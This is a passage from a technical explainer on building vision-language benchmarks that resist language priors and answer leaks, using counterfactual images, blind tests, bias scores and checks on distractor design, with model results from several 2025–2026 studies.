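They then inverted the usual value. For colour, they asked LLaVA-Next what colour the object was and picked the new colour from the five common colours the model ranked least likely. They skipped colours close to the original, such as orange for a red object. For size, they used GPT-4o to estimate each object's real dimensions and reversed the size order within pairs that differed at least tenfold, so that a fly, for example, became bigger than a strawberry. LLaVA-Next was also one of the models tested, so the colour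 items depended partly on its predictions.

To edit the pictures, the team used software that outlines an object. Changing only the hue inside the outline turns a strawberry blue and keeps its seeds and shadows. White and grey objects also need more saturation, because changing the hue alone has little effect on them. For size, the team rescaled the two objects and lined them up on a dashed line so that the smaller one wouldn't just look farther away. The finished set has 575 colour pairs and 877 size pairs, each with an ordinary and a counterfactual image.

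The last step is to verify the images. In an October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which used Gemini for the editing, two annotators answered each item without knowing the intended answer. The team kept an image only if both gave that answer and found the picture clear and realistic. Of 936 counterfactual candidates, 510 passed. About 90% of the colour and shape edits succeeded, but only 36% of the edits to the number of legs did, so a counting set needs nearly three candidates for every usable image. Gemini also generated or redrew the ordinary images, so both halves of the set came from the same source, but editing can still leave traces that distinguish them.

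### One usual answer and two unusual ones

Visual CounterFact pairs each ordinary image with one counterfactual image. ViLP, the benchmark in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025), uses two counterfactual images. It has 300 questions, each with three images. For example, the question of which pink animal is standing on one leg in the water comes with images of a flamingo, a tiger and a penguin. The model answers in one word, without a list of options.

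For a question $Q$, a counterfactual image $I$, the usual answer $a_{\text{prior}}$ and the unusual answer $a_{\text{test}}$, the designers aimed for

$$P(a_{\text{prior}}\mid Q)\ge\delta_1,\qquad P(a_{\text{test}}\mid Q,I)\ge\delta_2,$$

$$P(a_{\text{test}}\mid Q)\le\delta_4,\qquad P(a_{\text{prior}}\mid Q,I)\le\delta_4.$$

The question alone should strongly suggest "flamingo" and make "tiger" very unlikely, and the image should reverse both. A further condition, with threshold $\delta_3$, requires the image to substantially change the whole distribution of answers. The team used people's expectations as a guide and wrote the items with help from language models. They generated the images with DALL-E 3 and Flux, sometimes making hundreds of attempts at one picture.

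A blind test suggests that the questions work as intended. GPT-4o was given only the text, which included an introductory sentence stating the usual fact, such as that flamingos often stand on one leg. It was right on 92.3% of the items with the usual answer and on none of the 600 with an unusual one. Without the introductory sentence, it scored 71.3% on the usual items and 0.2% on the unusual ones.

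The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models. With the introductory fact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 70.0% of the counterfactual images, GPT-4o on 66.2% and people on 98.3%. The fact was meant to mislead, but removing it lowered GPT-4o's score to 56.0%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact helped by indicating what the question was about. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker model, improved without it, from 35.3% to 41.5%.

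Some questions do not make clear whether they are about the picture or the world. One states that Red Square is in Moscow and then asks which city it is located in "from the image", with London as one of the unusual answers. GPT-4o answered "Moscow" for all three images, which counts as two errors, but a person who knows where Red Square is could defend the answer.

### Where the image wins and where the prior wins

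Golovanevsky and colleagues included this distinction in their test by asking both "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" Only the first can be answered from the image. The table shows accuracy (%) on colour for three models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | "This", ordinary image | "This", counterfactual | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
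| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

An unusual colour lowered the models' scores by at most about 4 points when the question was about the strawberry in the picture. Their main error was relying on the picture instead of a prior. When shown a blue strawberry, they often answered that most strawberries are blue.

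The researchers also used early decoding to examine how these answers form. A model processes its input in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into words. Early decoding converts the earlier layers' outputs too, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For "most" questions about counterfactual images, the usual colour gained probability in LLaVA-Next's middle and late layers, but the visible colour overtook it in the last few. For "this" questions, the visible colour was already more probable than the usual one by the middle layers.

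The paper presents this as a general pattern in which priors come first and pixels override them later. Its counts support that mainly for LLaVA-Next, where the two answers swapped places at least once on 58% of the colour items with a "most" question. The figure was 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro, and in Janus-Pro the swaps were more often towards the usual colour.

Counting gives a very different result. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) had an image generator draw an ordinary subject and then change the number of one part, to make, for example, a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People checked all 554 pairs. Most of the counts are small, so counting should be easy. Across 16 models, mean accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 91.6% for ordinary images and 49.5% for counterfactual ones. Human accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%, but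 these figures come from the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes.

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on counterfactual ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the counterfactual images, with 64.6% and 62.1%. The team turned off step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models than Sonnet 5 now exist, so these are not the best scores possible today.

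In about 77% of their errors on counterfactual images, models gave the usual count. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, the figure would be about 33%. Models were also much more likely to miss a removed part than an added one, giving the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed and 22% to 36% of images with parts added. Designers should therefore report additions and removals separately, because the mix of the two can change the overall score substantially.

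In Wang and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL 32B was right on 70.0% of counterfactual colours but 4.2% of counterfactual leg counts, so the gap between colour and counting does not come only from differences between the two datasets. A colour usually covers most of an object and is visible at a glance, while counting requires the model to find every part.

PriVE-Bench, introduced in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of properties. It has 1,469 counterfactual images in five groups: missing parts, changed counts, altered logos and monograms on fashion items, unusual versions of common objects, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. The prompts state the usual fact before asking the question, so the benchmark is a deliberate stress test. The table gives results in percent, averaged over the five groups. The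 last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the relevant area was cropped or enlarged, whichever worked better for that model.

| Model | Ordinary image | Counterfactual | Gave the usual answer to the counterfactual | Effect of crop or zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | −2.2 |
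| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | −1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | −5.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | −5.2 |

All eight models date from 2025. Counting was again the hardest group, and on it the models gave the usual answer 77.9% of the time on average. Altered logos and monograms were next, at 68.4%.

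### Can models see the evidence they ignore?

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that weak counting would spread errors over different numbers, so errors concentrated on the usual count show that models favour their priors. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that cannot make out the legs might guess "four", the usual number for a dog. It would then make the same error as a model that could count the legs but did not. Separating the two explanations requires changing something other than the evidence and checking whether accuracy recovers.

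Several such changes helped a little. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy on counterfactual images by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images had been altered. Step-by-step reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models where the researchers tried it. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the image alone seems to trigger the prior.

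Worked examples had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues put 16 solved items in the prompt, balanced by answer and mixing ordinary and counterfactual images. This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs from 33.0% to 53.7%. Stating the misleading prior before the question, such as that dogs typically have four legs, lowered the starting accuracy to 28.9%, but the examples still raised it to 51.0%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's separate figures for counterfactual images (up 32.6 points) and ordinary ones (down 7.0) would average to a gain of about 15 points, not 20.7.

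In a separate run that started from 32.1%, replacing the example images with blank ones lowered accuracy to 28.4%, so the gain does not come from a longer prompt. The researchers also blocked the parts of the image representation that encoded the animal's identity, without giving any examples, and accuracy rose to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 28.2%. This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors and that the model can count at least some of the legs it ignores.

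Examples help less when the counting itself is hard. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer, and inconsistent for groups of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which involve no animal prior.

Giving the model a closer look is less reliable. In PriVE-Bench, crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for the open models or made them worse. On counting, even the better of the two views lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. These views were prepared in advance around the altered area, so a model that had to choose where to zoom might do worse. Showing the ordinary and counterfactual images side by side helped more often. Seven of the eight models improved, GPT-5 by 7.8 points, but Gemma-3-12B lost 8.0.

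Luo and colleagues tried to reduce the problem through training. A common method trains a model to prefer the better of two answers about an image, but the model can sometimes identify the better answer from the text alone. Their method, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the image. The model learns to give the answer a higher probability with the original image than with a version that is blurred, pixelated or edited to change its content. The models themselves wrote the questions and answers for the training images.

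The gains were modest. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ViLP's counterfactual images rose from 29.7% to 34.2%, or 27 more correct answers out of 600. The common method reached 31.3% with the same procedure for generating data. Accuracy on the ordinary images also rose, from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the model had not simply learned to avoid usual answers. Cambrian-8B rose from 8.7% to 20.8%, but part of that gain may have come from learning to follow the format, since about 62% of its original replies had failed because they were not a single word.

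### When the odd answer is always right

If a test contains only counterfactual images, the unusual answer is always correct, and a model that has learned to choose it can get full marks without examining the images. The test then replaces the shortcut of choosing the usual answer with the reverse shortcut. Training on *ORIC* may have had this effect, by teaching a model that likely objects were usually absent.

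Suppose a designer edits a dog to have five legs and asks how many it has, with the options four and five. The designer can add the unedited picture and a second question, about ears, with the options two and three. This makes four cells:

| Image | How many legs? | How many ears? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 4 | 2 |
| Dog with five legs | 5 | 2 |

The next table shows how three rules would score as the designer adds cells. None of them involves counting anything.

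| Rule | Edited dog, legs only | Both dogs, legs only | All four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the unusual number | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Choose the unusual number if the image looks edited | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Always choose the usual number | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Adding the ordinary dog defeats the first rule but not the second, because a model might notice that the edited picture is strange and pick the strange answer. The ear question defeats the second rule as well, since the five-legged dog still has two ears. No rule gets both questions right for both pictures, so every rule scores zero if credit requires all four correct answers.

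Always giving the usual answer still yields 75% average accuracy, because three of the four correct answers are the usual ones. The designer can fix this by replacing the ordinary dog with one that has four legs and three ears. Each picture is then ordinary for one question and counterfactual for the other, and all three rules score 50%. Both pictures are also edited, so traces of editing no longer show which answer to choose.

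A model shown a five-legged dog might still detect that the legs look wrong and choose five without counting them. Adding a three-legged dog and offering three, four and five as options would make it choose between two unusual answers. ViLP's sets of three images have this advantage, but its main score covers only the counterfactual images, so it does not penalise a model that never gives the usual answer.

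Existing benchmarks avoid the problem to different degrees. CounterCount asks only about the part that changed, so the usual count is always wrong on its counterfactual images. Its four answer options reduce the problem, since a model that rejects the usual count must still choose among three. Some of its ordinary images have several edited versions with different parts changed, so its designers could ask about the unchanged parts without making new images. Visual CounterFact's "most" questions partly address it, because the usual colour is the correct answer even when the image shows another.

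Wang and colleagues' task about which way an object faces is more vulnerable to guessing. "Up" and "down" are correct only on edited images, and the other four directions only on ordinary ones. A model that could recognise the edited images could therefore guess between two answers instead of six. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this split cannot separate the effect of a prior about the object from the effect of the two directions being rare.

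The counting examples could also have taught the model to avoid the usual number, since many showed animals with an unusual number of legs. The drop in accuracy on ordinary images fits that explanation. But 16 examples of counting plain shapes, which have no usual number, raised accuracy from 32.1% to 43.5%. That is about half the gain from animal examples, and it cannot come from learning to avoid the usual number.

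ContraSense, the benchmark in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026), has 4,698 items with generated images that break expectations about setting, attributes, size, physics or function. One example is a floating piano. One type of question asks for the most striking oddity in the image, so the correct answer is an oddity by design. On a selected subset where every question concerned something unusual, GPT-4.1 scored 71.6% on this type and 45.0% overall. It may tend to pick the strangest option, or this type of question may be easier for it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20.4% on the same type, which is about chance with five options, so a preference for odd answers did not help every model.

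### Ordinary images need the same questions

ContraSense also shows why the ordinary half of a test has to match the counterfactual half. Lin and colleagues compared ContraSense with a separate set of images that fit common sense. They scored each image by the model's weakest result across six types of question, then averaged the scores. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored highest of the models on ContraSense, at 60.0%, compared with 86.1% on the ordinary set. People scored 96.0% on ContraSense.

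The 26-point gap is hard to interpret because the two sets differ in more than whether their contents are usual. They show different scenes, and the ordinary set has questions about what objects are for instead of questions about oddities. When the researchers replaced every image with noise, the models still averaged over 95% on the ordinary set's commonsense questions but did much worse on the oddity questions in ContraSense.

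The result with noise shows that those commonsense questions do not test vision, since general knowledge is enough to say what a fork is for, but it does not show how often models fail to use a clear image. Matched image pairs that share a question, like those in VQA v2, test that better.

### From strange images to ordinary photographs

Counting the legs of five-legged dogs has no practical use in itself. These tests are useful if they predict errors on real photographs, but none of the six studies checks this directly.

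The prior is right for most photographs, so relying on it lowers average accuracy only slightly. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a collection break the usual pattern and models do as well on them as on CounterCount's counterfactual images. Average accuracy would be 91.2% instead of 91.6%. The additional errors would be concentrated in the exceptions. They could still matter a great deal if the task were to find those exceptions, such as machines with missing parts, and CounterCount's results for removed parts are worrying for that kind of work.

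Scores on ordinary images are a poor predictor of scores on counterfactual ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on CounterCount's ordinary images but scored below the 16-model average on its counterfactual ones. In PriVE-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5 on ordinary images and 6.4 points lower on counterfactual ones. Counterfactual items therefore measure something that ordinary items do not, but this could be a general difficulty with strange pictures as well as reliance on priors.

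The evidence is mixed on whether an image's strangeness itself affects how models perform. People find the pictures easy, and models name a strawberry's unusual colour nearly as well as its usual one, so strangeness alone does not make models fail. Luo and colleagues also found that more realistic versions of their images could be harder, so an artificial style probably doesn't explain the failures on ViLP. But Zhou's classifier for distinguishing near construction workers from far ones worked only on edited scenes.

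Real exceptions, such as three-legged dogs, white strawberries, and albino birds, would provide a better test. A designer could collect a few hundred photographs of them, match each with an ordinary photograph, and test the same models on both sets and on edited images of the same properties. If a model's score on the edited images predicted its score on the real exceptions better than its score on the ordinary photographs did, the edited images would be a good substitute. Until someone does this, a low score on counterfactual images is a reason to check a model on real exceptions, but it does not show how often the model will fail on them.

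## Checking that the answer cannot be picked out without the evidence

Careful choices of objects, options and images make leaks less likely, but a designer still has to test for them. The easiest test is to withhold the image and see whether the items can still be answered. After that, the designer can train a model on the text of the items, compare the options with one another and search the images for traces of editing. These later checks can find leaks that the earlier ones miss.

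### The blind test

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six public benchmarks, with and without the images. They summarise the results in a "mirage score":

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

In these March 2026 results, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

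The mirage score does not correct for guessing. The VQA-Rad benchmark consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that was right 80% of the time with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, even if the questions contained no clues to the answers. Subtracting chance accuracy from both accuracies before dividing gives a fairer figure. The table shows both versions for the three benchmarks where the study reports how many items each model answered correctly without images. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects and has four options per item. The other two cover medicine and microscopy and have five.

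| Model | MMMU-Pro: mirage score, corrected | MedXpertQA-MM: mirage score, corrected | MicroVQA: mirage score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63%, 45% | 67%, 52% | 71%, 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73%, 57% | 75%, 64% | 71%, 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55%, 35% | 49%, 31% | 47%, 25% |

The corrected figures still show a serious leak, but a less extreme one than the paper's summary describes. According to the summary, every model got more of its accuracy from the text alone than from adding the images. By the corrected figures, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on two of the three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

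The wording of the prompt affects the result. In the main test, the prompt did not mention that the image was missing, and Kołos and colleagues ran their blind test the same way. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. They suggest that a model told to guess does not use some of the patterns it uses when the prompt implies that there is an image. The cause is uncertain because the second prompt also asked for a written reason and they tested only one model this way. A designer can run both versions and use the higher score.

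A model's explanation is no substitute for the test. Gemini-3-Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people in a crowd photograph that nobody had attached.

A model's blind accuracy on a public benchmark may also come partly from memory. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and every prompt in the main test named the benchmark. If designers run the blind test before they publish their items, memory of those items can't affect the result.

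One response to a leak is to rewrite the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Six open models then gave free-form answers to the original and new questions, with and without the image. The table shows their average accuracy and the share of it they kept without the image.

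| Source of the question | With image | Without image | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 50.3% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Rewritten from the original question | 24.0% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Built from simpler questions about the image | 33.2% | 5.7% | 17% |
| Built from the original and a chat about the image | 38.7% | 7.7% | 20% |
| Written from the image alone | 18.2% | 3.0% | 16% |

Singla and colleagues conclude that the new questions need the image. The low blind scores support this, but the original questions do equally well on this test. Rewriting made the questions much harder without reducing the share of accuracy that remains when the image is removed. A low blind score can also mean that a question has no clear answer. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers to the questions written from the image alone, compared with 12% to 22% for the other new questions.

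These blind scores aren't comparable with the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option items, because a random guess at a free answer is almost never right. Adding options could make some questions answerable without the evidence again. AI2D, one of the 21 sources, is a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models its questions without the diagrams, and the models averaged 66.7%.

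A designer should also report the blind test results separately for each type of item. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the gain from adding the image ranges from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten subject areas. An average over all ten would hide the areas where the image hardly matters.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) labels each answer by comparing it with the one the model gives without the image, but treats the label only as a proxy for whether the model used the image. If the two answers match, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed its guess.

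### Training a text model on the test set

In a blind test, a model that has not been trained on the test can use only what it already knows, so it cannot know that the keyboard is always the right answer in one particular test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for patterns like this with their Test-set Stress-Test, described in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*.

They split the test into five parts, train a language model on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and have it answer the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the fifth once, so the model never trains on the items it is answering. Each item $x$, with question $Q$, options $O$ and correct answer $y$, then gets a bias score:

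$$s(x)=P_{\text{trained without }x\text{'s part}}(y\mid Q,O).$$

A score near 1 means this item's answer could be learned from the text of the other items alone. The table shows how much training helped a version of Qwen2.5-7B that was given no images.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 points |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 points |
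| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 points |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 points |

CV-Bench and VSI-Bench leaked the most. Their questions come from templates, which makes regularities easier to learn.

Several of the patterns concern particular objects. In CV-Bench's depth questions, "keyboard" and "clothes" were correct every time they appeared as options. Some VSI-Bench questions are about the order in which objects appear in a video of a room. For these, the clock came fourth in all 50 correct answers that included one, and ceiling lights came first in more than 80% of the correct answers that included them.

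Other patterns are ordinary object priors. VSI-Bench also includes questions about how large an object is, and its dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. Brown and colleagues trained a simpler model, a random forest, on features such as the average size of each kind of object in the training parts. It scored 61.4% on the size questions, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most common answer. The average size accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy. Ceiling lights were much safer to ask about because their sizes varied more, with an average of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm.

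These two kinds of pattern matter to different degrees when the models being evaluated have not been trained for the test. Any model may know how big a dishwasher is, but it can learn that the clock comes fourth only from this test or from items made in the same way. Developers often do train on similar data. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using other rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it, so almost all of the improvement was possible without seeing the video.

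Before this training, the model scored 25.9% blind, below the 34.0% it could get by always giving the most common answers, so an ordinary blind test would have suggested that VSI-Bench had no leak.

To repair the benchmark, Brown and colleagues use Iterative Bias Pruning:

1. Compute the bias score of every remaining item.
2. Stop if all the scores are below a chosen threshold, or if the number of items removed has reached a set limit.
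3. Otherwise, remove a small batch of items, chosen mainly for their high scores.
4. Retrain the model on what is left and start again.

On VSI-Bench, this removed 937 of 3,056 items, including 36.8% of the counting questions and 26.2% of the questions about order. The next table compares LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on the original benchmark and the reduced version, VSI-Bench-Debiased.

| Version | Training on similar items | With video | Without video |
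|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 36.7% | 25.9% |
| Original | Yes | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Debiased | No | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| Debiased | Yes | 48.7% | 32.0% |

Debiasing only partly fixed the problem. On the original version, training raised the blind score 92% as much as it raised the score with video. On the debiased version, it still raised the blind score 67% as much.

The method can also miss shortcuts when the test is small. A set of 500 items leaves only 400 for training, so a low score may mean that the model had too few examples to learn from. With far more examples, a model can score well without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than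 10% on average.

A designer can also test for object priors by repeating the training with the names of the objects in each image added to the text. If accuracy rises well above that of the text-only version, the object names help predict the answers. When a question asks whether an object is present, the designer should leave that object's name out, since including it would supply the evidence.

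### Comparing the options with one another

Options can give away the answer even when each looks equally plausible on its own. RAVEN, a set of computer-drawn pattern puzzles from 2019, offers eight possible tiles to complete each puzzle. Its designers made each distractor by changing one attribute of the correct tile, such as its colour, so the correct tile had the most in common with the others. In 2021 Hu and colleagues showed that a model trained on the eight options without the puzzle could find the correct tile far more often than chance.

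A short calculation shows why. Suppose an item has four distractors and each changes a different attribute of the correct answer. Count the distance between two options as the number of attributes on which they differ. The correct answer is at distance 1 from each distractor, for a total of 4. Each distractor is at distance 1 from the correct answer but at distance 2 from each of the other three distractors, because both have been changed, so its total is

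$$1+2+2+2=7.$$

Choosing the option with the smallest total is then right every time.

Hu and colleagues repaired the set by building the options in steps. They start from the correct tile, change one attribute to get a second tile, change another attribute in both to get four, and change a third in all four to get eight. In the repaired set, I-RAVEN, each changed attribute has one value in half of the options and another in the other half. The totals below show that this design and two simpler ones remove the cue.

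| How the designer makes the distractors | Total for the correct answer | Total for each distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Four distractors, each changing a different attribute | 4 | 7 |
| Four distractors, two changing colour and two changing shape | 4 | 6 |
| Four distractors, all changing colour | 4 | 4 |
| Three distractors, covering every combination of two attributes | 4 | 4 |
| Seven distractors, covering every combination of three attributes | 12 | 12 |

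Changing only the colour works well if the colours have no natural order. With numbers, the correct answer could still stand out as the middle value, for example if the distractors for "3" were always 1, 2, 4 and 5.

TACIT's pattern puzzles probably have this weakness. Medeiros makes four distractors by cycling through four kinds of error, and if each kind appears once, the totals are exactly 4 and 7.

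The same weakness can affect puzzles without neat attributes. Suppose distractor $i$ differs from the correct picture in $d_i$ pixels, and the four distractors differ from it in separate places. The correct picture's total distance is $S=d_1+d_2+d_3+d_4$, and distractor $i$'s total is

$$S+3d_i,$$

which is always larger. A maze whose wrong paths each depart from the right one at a different point would fit this description. An untrained model might not use the rule, but a short program could, and Medeiros reports no test of the options alone.

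A designer can run that program before testing any model. It picks the option with the smallest total distance in each item and counts how often that option is correct. With five options, it should be correct close to 20% of the time. The same should be checked for the option with the largest total, because overcorrecting the set could make the answer the odd one out. To check for other cues, the designer can repeat Brown and colleagues' five-part training with the options as the only input. These checks don't detect distractors that don't fit the image. Detecting those requires the test with the image and options but no question.

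### Looking for traces of editing

When the distractors are edited images, the correct option may stand out as the only unedited one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *WOVEN* with a set of 36,076 items about how actions and events change a scene. In some items, the model sees a scene before a physical event, such as an object losing its support, and chooses the picture that shows what happens next. The researchers took the correct pictures from generated videos and used an image editor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, to make distractors that break a law of physics. They then ran the correct pictures through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing.

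This works only if the editor redraws the whole picture every time. If it redrew only the part it was changing, each distractor would have one redrawn patch and the correct picture might have none. Fan and colleagues checked this by comparing 864 distractors with their sources in the half of the picture farthest from the edit. Brightness there differed by an average of 3.8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 0.17 when they only resized the picture and restored it, so the editor does redraw the whole picture.

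They next tested whether traces of editing still gave away the correct picture. They trained a small neural network to tell correct pictures from distractors using 28-by-28-pixel squares taken far from the edit. The pictures show the same thing in those areas, so only traces of the editing could distinguish them. The experiment used 166 correct pictures and 278 distractors, and all pictures from the same source were kept together in either the training or the test data.

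A network can score slightly above 50% by chance, so the researchers also ran a permutation test. For each source they picked an option at random, labelled it as correct and repeated the whole procedure, ten times in all. This shows what scores to expect when nothing distinguishes the option labelled correct from the others.

| Correct option | Accuracy on squares | Accuracy with random labels | Ranking score for whole pictures | Ranking score with random labels |
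|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed through the editor | 51.1% | 50.9% | 0.532 | 0.520 |
| Left unedited | 55.9% | 50.5% | 0.718 | 0.508 |

The ranking score is the chance that the network rates a random correct picture as more likely to be correct than a random distractor, so 0.5 means it can't tell them apart. The second row shows that the network could detect editing when only the distractors had been edited. Without this result, the first row might only mean that the network was too weak.

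The ranking score of 0.532 is 1.4 standard deviations above the average with random labels. That could easily be chance, but ten repeats give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a faint trace remains possible. The network's input also excluded the edited areas, where traces might be strongest. Since these distractors were all edits of the correct picture, that picture could still have the smallest total distance to the others, which a designer would have to check separately.

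Fan and colleagues' training results show the value of changing the evidence as well as withholding it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the full training set, and its accuracy on new items rose from 26.4% to 89.3%. It scored 88.2% on items set in restaurants and on beaches, two settings absent from the training data. They then edited the starting pictures, for instance by moving or recolouring an object, and generated new videos of the same actions. On items made from these videos, the trained model scored only 38.3%, up from 21.1% before training.

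The altered items are not harder in general. People averaged 98.0% on them and 92.3% on the ordinary ones. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored about 79% on altered items and 65.8% on ordinary ones. The small model beat GPT-5.4 by more than 23 points on ordinary items, the kind it had trained on, but scored about 40 points lower than GPT-5.4 on altered items.

The model may have learned the typical result of each action and made little use of the particular scene, or it may have learned a real skill that doesn't extend to comparing pictures with small changes. This finding doesn't show which, but either way the score of 89.3% greatly overstates how well the model tracks what is in the picture. Testing it in new places did not reveal this, because the typical result of an action is much the same on a beach as in a kitchen.

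### How small a leak can go unnoticed

A leak check that finds nothing may simply have used too few items. If a model guesses on $n$ four-option items, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{n}},$$

or 1.9 points for 500 items. About 95% of the time, a guessing model will score between 21.2% and 28.8%. A designer who treats anything inside that range as chance will miss a true leak of 3.8 points about half the time, and will miss smaller ones more often.

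| Number of items | Range of scores consistent with guessing | Leak that the check will find 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5% to 33.5% | about 12.5 points |
| 500 | 21.2% to 28.8% | about 5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 23.1% to 26.9% | about 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 24.2% to 25.8% | about 1.2 points |

A rise of a few points in the blind score can represent a fair number of bad items. If 25 items in a set of 500 give away the answer completely and the rest leak nothing, the blind score rises by only 3.75 points. Those 25 could all be of one type, such as every question about a keyboard.

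Checking each type of item separately makes it easier to find a leak concentrated in one type, but it also produces false alarms. With 20 types and the usual 5% threshold, at least one type will probably appear to have a leak by chance, even if none does. The designer can use a stricter threshold or write new items of the suspect type and test them.

The ranges in the table also assume the items are independent. Ten questions about one photograph, or fifty from one template, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. A permutation test can account for this if it keeps related items together, as Fan and colleagues did with pictures from the same source. Testing more models does not fix this, because models with similar training tend to make the same guesses.

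### What filtering does to the items that remain

A designer who finds a leak may want to delete every item that a blind model answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues' proposed filter, B-Clean, tests every model under comparison without images and keeps only the items that all of them get wrong. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

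Much of that loss could be due to luck, as with the count of biased questions in MMStar. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 57.8% of four-option items and 48.8% of five-option items even with no leak, and the filter would delete those items. The observed losses are higher, so the leaks are real, but the share of deleted items is a poor measure of the size of the leaks.

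Yuan and colleagues use a more lenient rule. Five models answer each question eight times without the image. An item is removed only if their average accuracy is above 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions, so one lucky guess is not enough. This rule removed 40.7% of 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether filtering changes how models rank. Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models before and after B-Clean and two other filters, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. In the other study, B-Clean changed the order on two of three benchmarks, but it only swapped two models and left Gemini-3-Pro first on all three. After filtering, the swapped models' scores differed by five items on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so their new order could be chance. But GPT-5.1 originally led the other model by 8 points on MMMU-Pro, and it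 probably didn't lose that whole lead by chance.

The correlation of 0.98 also allows models of similar strength to change rank. GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. Filtering seems to matter little for telling strong models from weak ones, but more for comparing models of similar strength.

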